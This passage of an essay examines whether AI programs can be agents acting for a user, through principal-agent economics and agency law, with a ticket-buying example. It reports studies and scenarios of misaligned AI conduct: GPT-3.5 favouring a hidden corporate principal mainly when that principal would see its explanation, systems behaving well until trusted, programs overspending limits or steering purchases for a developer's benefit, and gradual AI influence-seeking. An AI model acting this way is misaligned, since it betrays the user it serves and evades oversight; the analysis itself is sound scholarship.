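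Whether the language-model agent also acted on her behalf depends on what using her power requires. If it is enough to pursue the purchase intentionally, under her authority, and to bring about her debt by doing so, then the agent could act on her behalf under Edlich and Vandieken's definition, provided that its tendencies and representations amount to an intention. On Ludwig's and Garcia-Godinez's accounts, it would also have to accept a role, and on Garcia-Godinez's it would have to be able to answer for how it carried out that role. Being able to answer for a role is harder for current systems than accepting one.

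A proxy may still be involved. Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both allow a principal to authorise a proxy who in turn authorises others. If Ana uses a travel company's booking service, the company can accept the task, answer for mistakes and pay compensation, so it would be natural to say that the company bought the ticket for her using the program. If Ana runs the program on her own computer, there is no company between her and the airline, even though the program may do exactly the same things.

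None of these accounts describes something that acts for a principal without acting. Edlich and Vandieken define a kind of action, and Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both require the proxy to exercise agency. The premise that whatever acts for a principal acts therefore stands, except in the idiom in which a standing order "acts for" a tenant. Status functions explain the appeal of that idiom. Once Ana, her bank and the airline accept that a certain output counts as her order, it can get her a seat and put her in debt just as a broker's order would, without the program having acted.

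The difference matters when the program exceeds its limit and pays 450. If the program is only a means by which Ana acts, the payment is like Ana typing the wrong figure herself, though she might have a complaint against whoever made the program. If it is her proxy in Garcia-Godinez's sense, the unauthorised purchase is not hers.

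## The economic model of principal and agent when the agent has no interests

Unlike Garcia-Godinez, economists don't require an agent to accept a role or answer for it, but they do give the agent its own utility function. A machine with no interests might seem unable to be an agent in this sense, or else seem a perfect one, since it has no interests to put ahead of the principal's.

### Why the agent has a utility function

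A principal who hires a person must make sure that the person will take the job and will work at it when nobody is watching. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) states these requirements as conditions on a contract that ties pay to a performance measure. Under the *participation condition*, the agent must expect to do at least as well from accepting the contract as from rejecting it. Under the *incentive condition*, the action the principal wants must be at least as good for the agent as any other. Both conditions compare how well the agent does under different options, so economists need a utility function to state them.

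Suppose Ana wants a seat on a sold-out flight and hires Lena, who now works for herself, to watch for cancellations. A seat is worth 100 to Ana. If Lena doesn't work hard, the chance of getting one is 0.5. If she does, it is 0.9, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 10. Ana can see whether she gets a seat but not how hard Lena worked. Lena's pay can't be negative, and her best alternative is worth 0 to her.

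A flat fee would give Lena no reason to work hard, so Ana offers a bonus, b, that she will pay only if she gets a seat. Lena will work hard if

0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.5b

which means that the bonus must be at least 25. The participation condition is easier to meet, because 0.9b − 10 is positive for any bonus above about 11. With a bonus of 25, Ana expects to pay 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. Lena gains 12.5 after subtracting the cost of her effort, and Ana keeps 90 − 22.5 = 67.5.

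| Arrangement | Chance of a seat | Ana expects to pay | Ana keeps | Lena gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, no bonus | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Lena, bonus of 25 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Lena, if Ana could see her effort and pay for it | 0.9 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| A machine that costs 10 to run | 0.9 | 10 | 80 | – |

Ana's agency cost is 12.5, the difference between the 80 she would keep if she could see Lena's effort and the 67.5 she keeps now. Competition between travel agents would not remove this cost. A rival who offered to do the job for a bonus of 20 would expect to gain 8 by working hard and 10 by taking it easy, so Ana would have no reason to expect him to work hard.

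The cost depends on the rule that pay can't be negative. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes selling the project to the agent as a solution when the agent has money and doesn't mind risk. Lena would pay Ana 80 in advance and receive the full 100 if a seat turned up. Lena would then have every reason to work hard, and Ana would have her 80.

If Ana replaces Lena with a program that wants nothing, costs 10 to run and has the same 0.9 chance of getting her a seat, she keeps 80, as she would if she could see Lena's effort. The program doesn't find watching for cancellations tedious, so she needn't offer it a bonus, and it gives up no better alternative. She saves the extra pay that kept Lena working when Ana couldn't see her effort. The program would be a better choice than Lena as long as it cost less than 22.5 to run.

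In *Computational Agents to Support Cooperative Work*, Crowston and Malone (1988) predicted savings of this kind. They noted that employers can't be sure their employees will act in their interests, so they bear the costs of monitoring them or arranging incentives. Computers might reduce these costs because they have "no inherent interests of their own" and people can make them share a principal's values more precisely. Hadfield and Koh (2025) make a similar point in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Most people dislike work, but developers could in principle design an AI agent's reward so that it never shirks, and nobody would need to monitor it for shirking.

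### Agency cost without self-interest

Crowston and Malone add that making a computer share its principal's values also has a cost, so a perfect match may not be worthwhile. One of their examples is a buyer's agent that searches a database for the flight that best fits its principal's criteria. How well it serves her depends on how well those criteria describe what she wants.

Suppose Ana tells the fare-sorting program only to minimise the fare. It finds a direct flight for 260 and a ticket for 200 with a long layover, which she would pay 150 to avoid. It buys the cheaper ticket. Counting the layover, this costs her 350, so she is 90 worse off than with the direct flight. The program followed her instruction exactly and didn't shirk or take a commission, but she still lost more than Lena's self-interest would have cost her.

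Ana could prevent this by telling the program to treat a long layover as an extra 150 on the fare. But she would have to think of layovers, as well as distant airports, luggage fees and flights that leave before the trains start running. If writing all this down would take an afternoon that she values at 100, and she travels only once, she is better off accepting the loss of 90.

Crowston and Malone also describe a simple bargaining rule that can leave its user paying more than necessary. If a seller asks for x and the buyer will pay at most a lower price y, the program offers 2y − x. If the airline asks for 300 and Ana's limit is 250, the program offers 200, so splitting the difference would bring the price to exactly 250. But a seller who knows the rule can average the asking price and the offer to learn her limit, then hold out for it, even if he would have accepted 210. Crowston and Malone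 therefore say that users would have to keep such rules secret and perhaps add some randomness.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain losses like Ana's by comparing a machine's reward to a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and so give the agent a reason to do what the principal wants in all of them. Such a contract is normally impossible to write. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

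Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. The designer of a ticket program may not think of layovers, just as the parties to the pea contract may not think of hurricanes. He may decide covering them isn't worth the work, or may have no reliable way to measure how unpleasant a layover is. He may also leave the gap on purpose and revise the program once customers complain, as the parties to a contract sometimes plan to renegotiate it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would require the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

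People fill such gaps in ways that a simple program can't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot that receives a reward for each box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person working on the same terms would walk around it. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough for the robot, because breaking one might be justified if the boxes contained medical equipment that somebody urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution will need machines that can consult the norms around them, as people do.

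Ana's language-model agent might ask whether she minds a layover, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people complain about them. It would then be filling a gap in her instruction as Lena would, though not out of fear of losing a customer. But if it didn't ask, Ana couldn't make it more careful by threatening to go elsewhere, as she could with Lena.

Economists have argued that schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because a reward for scores draws effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A ticket program can have a similar problem. Suppose it subtracts the fare from a ticket's score and adds 10 for each point on a rough comfort rating. The ticket for 200 has a rating of 2 and scores −180, while the direct flight has a rating of 7 and scores −190, so the program buys the cheaper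 ticket. If the designer halves the weight on the fare, the scores become −80 and −60, and the program buys the direct flight. Ana gets a better result because the program gives less weight to the part of her goal that is easiest to measure. If the fare were the only term in the score, halving its weight would not change which ticket the program buys.

When many people use such programs, the programs' mistakes can also affect prices. Hadfield and Koh write that the errors won't distort prices if each buyer is small and the errors are random and independent. But if millions of programs all ignore layovers, airlines will have a reason to sell cheap flights with long layovers, even to customers who would pay more for shorter ones. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Liang in which imperfect "AI clones" search for partners on people's behalf. When compatibility depends on enough characteristics,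 even small errors in the clones make searching an infinite population worse than meeting two people in person.

### The dispute over whether the model fits AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note a seemingly critical difference between machines and human agents. People have their own utility functions and need incentives, whereas an AI system's designer sets its goal, so that goal should in principle match the designer's. But they say the system's goal comes from its *stated* reward, which may not be what the designer really wants. They call a system "weakly strategic" if its reward differs from its users' values, because each side then tries to do well by its own standard, even at the other's expense.

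This is too strong for the fare-sorting program, which doesn't anticipate what Ana will do or resist if she changes its instruction. An employee who stands to lose money under a new contract may have to be paid to accept it, but Ana can rewrite the program without offering it anything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss "strongly strategic" systems, which might have to be bought out in a similar way, but they call their ideas about these systems speculative. The fare-sorting program shows that an agency cost can arise without any strategy on the machine's part.

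The economist Robin Hanson has used principal-agent theory to criticise a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence while pursuing goals that differ from ours. Hanson took the scenario to imply enormous agency costs, and regarded the economic literature as strong evidence against costs that large. Christiano replied that his scenario requires only ordinary agency costs. AI systems could collect many gains the size of Lena's 12.5 and use them later to influence events. Economists' models estimate how much an agent can extract from a job but don't predict what it will do with the proceeds, so they neither support nor refute this part of the scenario.

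A more serious limitation is that nearly all of the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Ana knows that Lena can work hard or take it easy, but she may not realise that her language-model agent could reduce the fare by cancelling a ticket she already holds and using the refund. An economist could add this action to the model, but it would then follow almost immediately that the agent might take it and Ana might lose. Defenders of the approach answer that human agents surprise their employers too, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. That is a good defence of building such models, but the models don't help Ana identify the actions she has overlooked.

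Critics also object that the models assume enforceable contracts, and that courts might be unable to enforce a contract against a very capable AI system. One answer is that "contract" here is a metaphor for setting what the system is motivated to do, which requires no court. This is a good answer for the fare-sorting program, whose instruction is its code, but it is less convincing for a language-model agent, because nobody can set its goals so directly. Hadfield and Koh say of AI agents in general that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

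Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, make the strongest claim for the economic model. They argue that it fits whenever the agent has information that the principal lacks and goals that may differ from the principal's. They mainly discuss systems in which one language model divides a task among others, but they extend the claim to people who delegate to a language model. A language model can easily have such information, since it may have read documents that the principal hasn't seen, and nobody can yet reliably read its goals from its internal workings. The principal could check every step, but delegating is pointless if checking takes longer than doing the task.

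To show that their position covers the more worrying behaviour of AI systems, they apply two terms from economics:

- *Moral hazard* is the problem of hidden actions, as when Lena takes it easy. For Rauba and colleagues, an AI system that secretly works against its principal now is an example.
- *Adverse selection* is the problem of hidden characteristics, as when a dealer sells a bad car as a good one. Their example is a system that behaves well until people trust it and pursues different goals afterwards.

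They then answer three objections. The first is that real people don't maximise utility, so we shouldn't expect language models to. They reply that assuming agents maximise utility is a useful simplification, and that it may suit language models better than people because developers train the models to optimise an objective. This reply moves too quickly from how models are trained to how they behave in use, because a trained model need not pursue the objective used to train it.

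They consider the objection that better technology will remove the principal's lack of information, and answer that checking would still take time and resources even if it were possible. This seems right. Ana could read every page her agent visited, but then having it book the ticket would save her little or no effort.

The last objection is that we can't design incentives for AI systems that work as well as those for people. Rauba and colleagues reply that a principal can limit the possible outcomes or reward the agent for the outcomes she wants. The two methods work very differently on an agent without interests. A spending limit of 300 in the payment software will stop the fare-sorting program whether or not it wants anything, but a promised bonus will have no effect, because the program doesn't pursue bonuses. Rauba and colleagues' worked example is a miner who dislikes hard work. They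 set his bonus for finding gold at 100, although by their figures 30 would be enough. To apply the example to a language model, one has to say what corresponds to the miner's dislike of digging.

### Two principals and a shopping chatbot

Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, tested whether language models put a customer's wishes first. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a shop's chatbot and buy things in the customer's best interests, while also representing a named company. In one scenario the company was Shell, and the instructions described the chatbot as deeply committed to Shell's profits. The customer had $50,000 to spend and strongly preferred an electric car, though he would consider others. The chatbot could buy him a Tesla for $40,000 or a petrol Porsche for $50,000.

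The chatbot also had to explain its choice. Phelps and Ranson varied who it was told would see the explanation (Shell, the customer, both or neither) and ran each version 30 times at each of two randomness settings. GPT-4 bought the Porsche in about 233 of 240 runs. GPT-3.5 bought it in roughly 80 of the 117 recorded choices in which Shell would see the explanation, but in only 2 of the 92 in which it wouldn't. More choices are missing from the second group, but even if all of them were Porsche purchases, GPT-3.5 would have bought the car in only a quarter of that group's runs.

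In another scenario, the company was OpenAI and the customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. Both models chose the comedy every time. Phelps and Ranson report 480 cases, though their table lists 472.

Phelps and Ranson call these results clear evidence of a conflict between principal and agent. The models did override customers' first choices, but this doesn't show that they had interests. The instructions for the car purchase gave the chatbot a second principal, whose aims they described at much greater length than the customer's. Phelps and Ranson intended this as a stand-in for values that developers instil in training. GPT-3.5 looks like an employee who obeys the boss only when the boss is watching, but Shell could neither reward nor punish it. The sentence about who would read the explanation may only have changed which party's wishes had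 more influence on the model's text.

Ana could face the same problem without knowing it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) discusses "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose aims may shape an AI agent that supposedly serves its user. If an airline pays the developer to favour its flights, Ana may pay 30 more than she needs to. The developer gains from this, as a human travel agent would from a commission, but the program gains nothing.

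Later experiments bring the incentive condition back by giving the agent something to maximise. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) first trains an agent to respond optimally to a contract that gives it a share of the results. A second program, acting as the principal, then tries 21 different shares over 3,000 rounds and settles on one close to what the theory predicts. This shows that a principal can learn a good contract for an agent that pursues its payoff. Nobody has trained Ana's agent to pursue a share of her savings, so the result doesn't show that it would work harder for one.

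*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which one model can give up points to gather information that mainly helps the next model. It also summarises an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both principal and agent. The models acting as principals tended to choose enforceable incentive contracts over arrangements based on trust, and the players came closer to economists' predictions when they deliberated more. In games like these, the rules subtract points for effort. Models that play accordingly may be pursuing points, or they may know how such games usually go, and neither would show that they find effort unpleasant.

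In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) models long-running personal assistants as agents acting for a principal, without claiming that they have needs, feelings or subjective utility. Su defines an incentive as an allocation, such as a larger computation budget, that depends on verified results and changes what the assistant can do or what it receives. A promise of reward in the prompt doesn't count, and in an experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, such promises had no detectable effect on success. Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost.

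We might expect these findings from a machine that wants nothing. A promise doesn't help such a machine solve a problem, but more computation does, whether or not the machine wants to solve it. So the improvement isn't evidence that the assistants responded to an incentive. If Ana gave Lena a faster computer, Lena might find more seats without trying any harder.

### A divergence is enough

The participation and incentive conditions need an agent whose behaviour depends on what it will receive, but much of the rest of the theory doesn't. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, apply the theory to organisations that adopt language models. They recommend screening a model before adoption, for example with benchmark tests, and monitoring its output afterwards. Both would help Ana choose and supervise a ticket program that wanted nothing. They also discuss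 using bonuses to bind an agent, but their example is a human project manager who would otherwise rush out poor software to meet a deadline.

An agency cost arises only when something selects outcomes by a standard that differs from the principal's and the principal cannot see or correct the difference for free. Lena's standard differs from Ana's because Lena finds effort unpleasant. The fare-sorting program's standard differs because Ana's instruction was incomplete, and the shopping chatbot's differs because it had another principal. Lena's case is the only one we need the agent's feelings to explain.

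Ana's own mistake caused the loss of 90, and there was no conflict of interest, so she needs to improve her instruction rather than her offer of pay. Economists can still describe the program as maximising a utility function that falls as the fare rises. As with the planner, this description doesn't require the program to want anything.

A difference between the two standards can even help the principal. Hadfield and Koh recall an old result that bargainers often do better by sending someone less desperate for a deal. If Ana would pay up to 300 but gives her program a firm limit of 220, a seller who knows the limit may accept 220. But if the seller's program has an equally firm minimum of 280, there will be no sale, even if the seller would have accepted 200.

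The economic model therefore doesn't support the claim that only something with interests can be an agent. But because it requires so little of an agent, it also can't show that Ana's program acted for her. For example, a householder wants a warm room, but her thermostat is above a radiator and switches off the heating when that corner reaches 20 degrees. The rest of the room stays cold, and she may not discover why for weeks. She bears something very like an agency cost, though few people would say that the thermostat had been acting on her behalf.

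## Consent, authority and loyalty in the law of agency

A lawyer would not call the thermostat an agent, because the law of agency requires much more than a gap between what someone wants and what she gets. The *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* is the standard summary of these requirements in the United States. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its first Restatement of this judge-made law in 1933. Restatements are not statutes, but courts often rely on them.

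The American Law Institute's definition requires two persons, assent from both, control by the principal and a fiduciary relationship. It doesn't mention desire, so a sceptic who cites it against Ana's program has to rely on one of these requirements instead.

### Which requirements call for a mind

The table separates the requirements that concern legal status from those that concern what somebody believes or agrees to. It also includes the two main kinds of authority that allow an agent to bind the principal.

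| Requirement | What settles it | Does the agent need a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Two persons | Legal status | No, a company qualifies |
| The principal's assent | What the principal says or does | No |
| The agent's consent | What the agent says or does | Apparently |
| Control | The principal's right to give instructions and withdraw authority | Only enough to follow instructions |
| Actual authority | What the agent reasonably believes the principal wants | Yes |
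| Apparent authority | What a third party reasonably believes because of the principal | No |
| Fiduciary duty | Legal status, and perhaps motive | In dispute |

"Person" is a broad term in agency law. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) uses the phrase "person or entity", and a company can be an agent because its staff believe and agree on its behalf. An agent also doesn't need to be able to take on debts. Under the Restatement, any person can ordinarily receive the power to change someone else's legal position, and the agent's own capacity affects only what the agent owes. This fits the example of the six-year-old who puts milk on the family's account.

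Consent is harder to attribute to a program, although Kleinberger notes that consent can be informal or implied. If Ana sends a broker an order and he starts buying, he has agreed to act for her without saying so. A language-model agent also starts work when she instructs it. But we take the broker's conduct as agreement because we assume he understands what he is taking on and could have declined. He can also give up the role later, which ends his authority.

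Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that language-model agents can't yet form a genuine agency relationship, because both sides have to agree to one. One flaw they list is that a model may behave differently when a user rephrases the same instruction. This is a good reason for doubt, since an agreement that disappears when the user changes the wording doesn't commit anyone to much. But developers might correct that flaw, so it doesn't show that no machine could consent.

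Actual authority also depends on what the agent thinks the principal wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, for at most $100, so that it arrives by ten. One courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, the agent can reasonably conclude that the principal would want the courier. If the agent spends $150, he has probably exceeded his authority and owes the principal the extra $50. The fare-sorting program has no view of what Ana would want, but the language-model agent may have one if its internal states count as beliefs.

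Apparent authority doesn't depend on the agent's mind. Suppose Ana tells the airline that Lena books her travel, but privately sets Lena a limit of 300, and Lena pays 450. Lena had no actual authority to pay that much, but Ana is still bound if she led the airline to reasonably believe that Lena did. DeMott and Tan explain that an agent can't normally create apparent authority by her own conduct, because it has to come from the principal. If the law allowed programs to have apparent authority, a court could decide what Ana's program had the power to buy by asking what Ana had led the airline to believe, without finding out whether the program believed anything.

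### Programs as tools and as electronic agents

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a comment in the Institute's 2006 Restatement that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent under the common law. For the time being, the comment states, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that the comment is limited to the present, cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that took the opposite view.

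The comment fits the fare-sorting program well. It long predates language-model agents, but a court could apply it to them too, because it classifies programs by their legal status. For the same reason, it is not evidence that programs don't act. A court could accept that Ana's agent chose and bought the ticket and still treat the agent as her instrument.

American statutes use the word "agent" for programs without making them agents in the Restatement's sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Two such programs can form a contract for their users even if no human knows about it at the time. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic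 agent helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

So Ana can owe the airline her fare even though her program agreed to nothing. The official commentary on the uniform act describes an electronic agent as a tool with no volition. It adds that if programs learn to act autonomously, and not just automatically, courts may interpret the definition of an electronic agent to reflect this.

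A program can do this legal work with very little intelligence. *Agent* (Reagle, 1999) describes software that checks a website's privacy policy for a user called Alice. She lets sites collect her data only to complete a purchase, but this site collects it for direct marketing. The program compares the codes for the two purposes, finds no match and either asks Alice or ends the visit. Reagle sets aside whether the program is a person or has intentions, and thinks it more important to ask how it might fail Alice. She may not know what she wants, the software may record her preferences badly, or it may apply well-recorded preferences with poor results.

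Companies have sometimes tried to avoid responsibility by attributing actions to a separate agent. Riedl and Desai mention an Air Canada chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this, described the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's program, not a customer's. But it shows that a tribunal can assign responsibility for what a program writes without deciding whether the program acts.

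### Slaves and companies

Roman slaves had desires and plans of their own, but the law gave them no standing as persons. They could still create obligations for their masters. If a master put a slave in charge of a shop and the slave ordered wine for it, the seller could sue the master for the full price. If the master had only allowed the slave to manage a fund, the seller could generally recover no more than the fund was worth.

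The slave acted and wanted things even though he lacked legal personality. The Restatement's refusal to treat programs as persons is therefore no evidence about whether they have desires. A program also wouldn't necessarily gain desires if a legislature made it a person. Companies have had legal personality for centuries, and a company doesn't feel anything, however well it meets philosophers' conditions for a group agent. Yet a travel company can be Ana's agent in the full legal sense, with the power to bind her and a duty of loyalty to her.

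These two cases show that wanting things is not enough to make something a legal agent, and that the agent itself needn't feel anything. They don't show that a thing with no mind in or behind it could be one. The Roman slave understood the order for wine, and a company consents through people who understand what they are signing. Still, the Roman fund suggests a way to deal with a program that overspends and has no money to repay. A legislature could require sellers of such programs to set aside a deposit for each one, without first deciding whether the programs want anything.

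### Should programs be legal agents?

Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law should treat sufficiently capable programs as agents of their users, in order to protect users and the people they deal with, not to give programs rights. If Ana's program is only a tool, she may have to pay even when it exceeds her limit, whereas if it were her agent, she would be bound only if it had actual or apparent authority. But she would also lose some excuses because, as DeMott and Tan explain, a principal is generally treated as knowing, in her dealings with others, what her agent knows in connection with its duties. If the program had read that the fare was non-refundable, Ana would count as knowing it too.

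One can defend this proposal without claiming that the program consents. A dispute over the ticket would be between Ana and the airline, and both know what she authorised or appeared to authorise. Consent matters mainly between principal and agent, because it protects people from owing loyalty and obedience they never agreed to, and a program that can't owe anything doesn't need that protection.

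Kolt's survey of the debate shows how far lawyers disagree. Matthew Scherer thinks agency law suits AI systems because it already allows for agents who use their discretion and depart from their instructions. Anthony Bellia objects that the relationship between a program and its user would be unrecognisable as agency. Drawing on Chopra and White, Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law may become stronger as programs become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful when programs become more autonomous, because the law assumes that an agent who exceeds its authority is itself responsible.

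Chesterman is right that someone other than the program must bear the loss. If neither Ana nor the program has to pay the airline, the loss will fall on the airline or the program's developer. That is a serious problem for simply applying agency law to programs, but a court can still use apparent authority to decide whether Ana is bound.

For harm to strangers, Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) proposes an analogy with the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside that scope if he pursues an independent course of conduct that he doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. A delivery driver who goes to see a friend in another town may be acting outside the scope of his employment. If Ana's program posts a false accusation against an airline while trying to get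 her a refund, this test is hard to apply, because we don't know whether the program intended to serve her, or whether it intended anything.

In a 2024 essay, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid the difficulty by describing AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They argue that the people who design, deploy and use the programs are responsible, and that the law should judge what the programs do by objective standards. A court could ask whether reasonable care would have prevented the false accusation, or treat its foreseeable consequences as if someone had intended them. Without such standards, a company might escape liability wherever the law requires an intention by using a program instead of an employee. This seems the right approach to harm, and it doesn't depend on whether machines have desires. But it leaves open whether the program acted for Ana, because courts can also apply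 objective standards to the design of a lawnmower, which acts for no one.

Other lawyers use agency law mainly as a guide to design. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens" and doesn't examine how it would apply directly to AI agents. He imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to turn this into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A lawyer would ask which methods the instruction authorises, when the agent must report back and whether it may delegate. Kolt thinks developers and regulators should ask the same questions, but he doubts that the usual remedies will work. Financial penalties may have no effect on a program, and people may be unable to monitor one that works very fast.

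Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat the law of human agents as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to meet them. Programs usually deal with one another through interfaces that accept only certain requests. An airline's interface could, for example, refuse any booking that exceeds a limit registered by the customer. Such a limit might restrain Ana's program more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains Lena. But an interface can check only what someone has designed it to check, and it can't easily detect whether the program chose a flight for Ana's benefit. Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists' theories of agents leave out loyalty and conflicts of interest.

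### Many hands on one program

Cheong, Mahari and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Aren't Agents*, think that even comparing programs with human agents can mislead people, because a user who hears the word "agent" may assume that the program owes her loyalty. They argue that a program can't be a legal agent because it can't form agreements, own property or lose a licence, and that programming it to behave dutifully doesn't give it a duty. In their view, if the user has an agent, it is the company that provides the program.

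Their examples show that similar software can stand in quite different legal relationships:

- If a chatbot merely looks up the cheapest flights, there is no agency relationship, because nothing it does affects the user's dealings with others.
- If an airline's own program books the flight, the user is at best the third party, with the airline on the other side of the deal.
- If a fictional literary agency uses a program to offer an author's book to publishers, the agency is her agent and the program is its means of working for her.

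A subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. Cheong and colleagues argue that the program in the last example can't be one, because a subagent has to answer to the author and put her interests before the agency's, and a program can do neither. The author would therefore have to seek a remedy from the agency if the program sent her book to the wrong publishers.

Cheong and colleagues add that a program would be unfit to be a legal agent even if it had legal personality, because its loyalty is always divided. The companies that train and host the model, the developer who builds the product and the user all help determine what the program does, and developers' instructions normally override the user's. If the program obeyed only the user, it might help her commit crimes.

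This argument treats two kinds of limit as the same. A human agent also has to refuse some instructions, since under the Restatement an agent has to obey only lawful ones. If a developer's rule stops the program from using a stolen card, Ana's claim to its loyalty is no weaker than her claim to Lena's. A rule that makes the program prefer one airline in return for payments to the developer is different, because a human agent would not be allowed to follow such a rule without telling Ana. Cheong and colleagues show that many people can influence the program, but loyalty is at risk only when some of them use that influence against Ana.

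### Loyalty as motive and as conduct

The argument from loyalty relies on the claim that only something with interests or desires can put a principal's interests before its own. Whether this is true depends on what loyalty is.

Lionel Smith, a scholar of fiduciary law, holds that loyalty depends on motive, so a travel agent who books the best flight for Ana only because it pays the highest commission hasn't been loyal, even though a loyal agent would have booked the same ticket. The Restatement's general rule, that an agent must act loyally "for the principal's benefit", can be read this way, since acting *for* someone's benefit suggests a purpose. If loyalty requires a motive and a machine has none, the machine can be neither loyal nor disloyal, and Ana would have no reason to fear that it would betray her.

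The more specific rules mostly concern conduct. According to the Restatement, an agent must not take a benefit from a third party because of the agent's role, deal with the principal on behalf of an opposing party, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent who is given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, buys them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. A program with no bank account and no use for money won't do that, so by this standard it might be a more reliable agent than any person.

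A loyal agent must act for its principal as well as not take bribes, so a pocket calculator doesn't count as loyal merely because it takes none. If Ana's agent keeps looking for what suits her, passes over sellers' special offers that don't, and tells her about anything that might change her mind, its conduct is loyal in a sense in which a calculator's is not. It would be odd to insist that the agent must also be tempted, since we don't think less of a trustee's loyalty because she has never wanted to steal.

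The trustee nevertheless *owes* loyalty, and a court can hold her to it. A program may behave loyally without owing anything, just as a bank's software may pay out the right amount without being in debt. If the sceptic means that the program has no fiduciary duty, he is right under current law, because the program lacks the legal standing to owe one. Feelings are not required, since companies have none and still owe such duties. So the sceptic has a good legal argument against calling the program Ana's agent, but that argument doesn't depend on whether the program wants anything.

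A machine without interests of its own can still act under a conflict of interest. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants to buy something for less than $500. Her program finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the program has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did the same would break her duty of loyalty.

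A company can build in such a preference through training or through instructions that the user never sees, much as Phelps and Ranson's instructions committed their shopping chatbot to Shell's profits. The Restatement already covers disloyalty without personal gain, because it forbids an agent to use the principal's property or information for her own purposes or a third party's. Loyalty therefore requires an agent to put the principal's interests before her own and before those of other people who might use her. A machine with no interests can still fail to meet the second requirement.

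### Training agents to protect a principal

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower kind of loyalty, which it defines as controlling information. An agent should not give an opponent private facts that the opponent could use against the principal, and it should not let misleading material change its decisions. The researchers wrote 10,298 test cases in six areas, including bargaining and financial advice, and kept 1,041 for the final tests.

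In the bargaining cases, the agent knows some facts that it may disclose and some that it should protect. Another language model plays the opponent. It sees only the conversation and tries to work out the protected facts. A third model judges how much the opponent could recover, and the leakage score is

L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of a fact, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how fully the opponent could recover it, from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana's agent must protect her limit of 300 (w = 3) and her need to be home by Friday (w = 2). If its reply reveals the limit completely (s = 1) and hints at the deadline (s = 0.33), the leakage is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33) / 5, or about 0.73.

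An agent could keep every secret by saying nothing, so Huang and colleagues also score its progress on the task. The reward is this score minus half the leakage. If Ana's agent scores 0.67 for progress, its reward is about 0.30 after the deduction for leakage, compared with 0.67 if it had made the same progress without revealing anything. During training, the model produces several replies to the same situation, and the training method makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

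The researchers first establish which decision the honest evidence supports. They then add misleading material, such as invented endorsements or false urgency, and check whether the agent still makes that decision. The table shows average results before and after training, in per cent.

| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7 → 19.0 | 52.5 → 59.5 | 53.7 → 65.7 |
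| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 → 5.6 | 58.1 → 62.8 | 58.6 → 71.3 |
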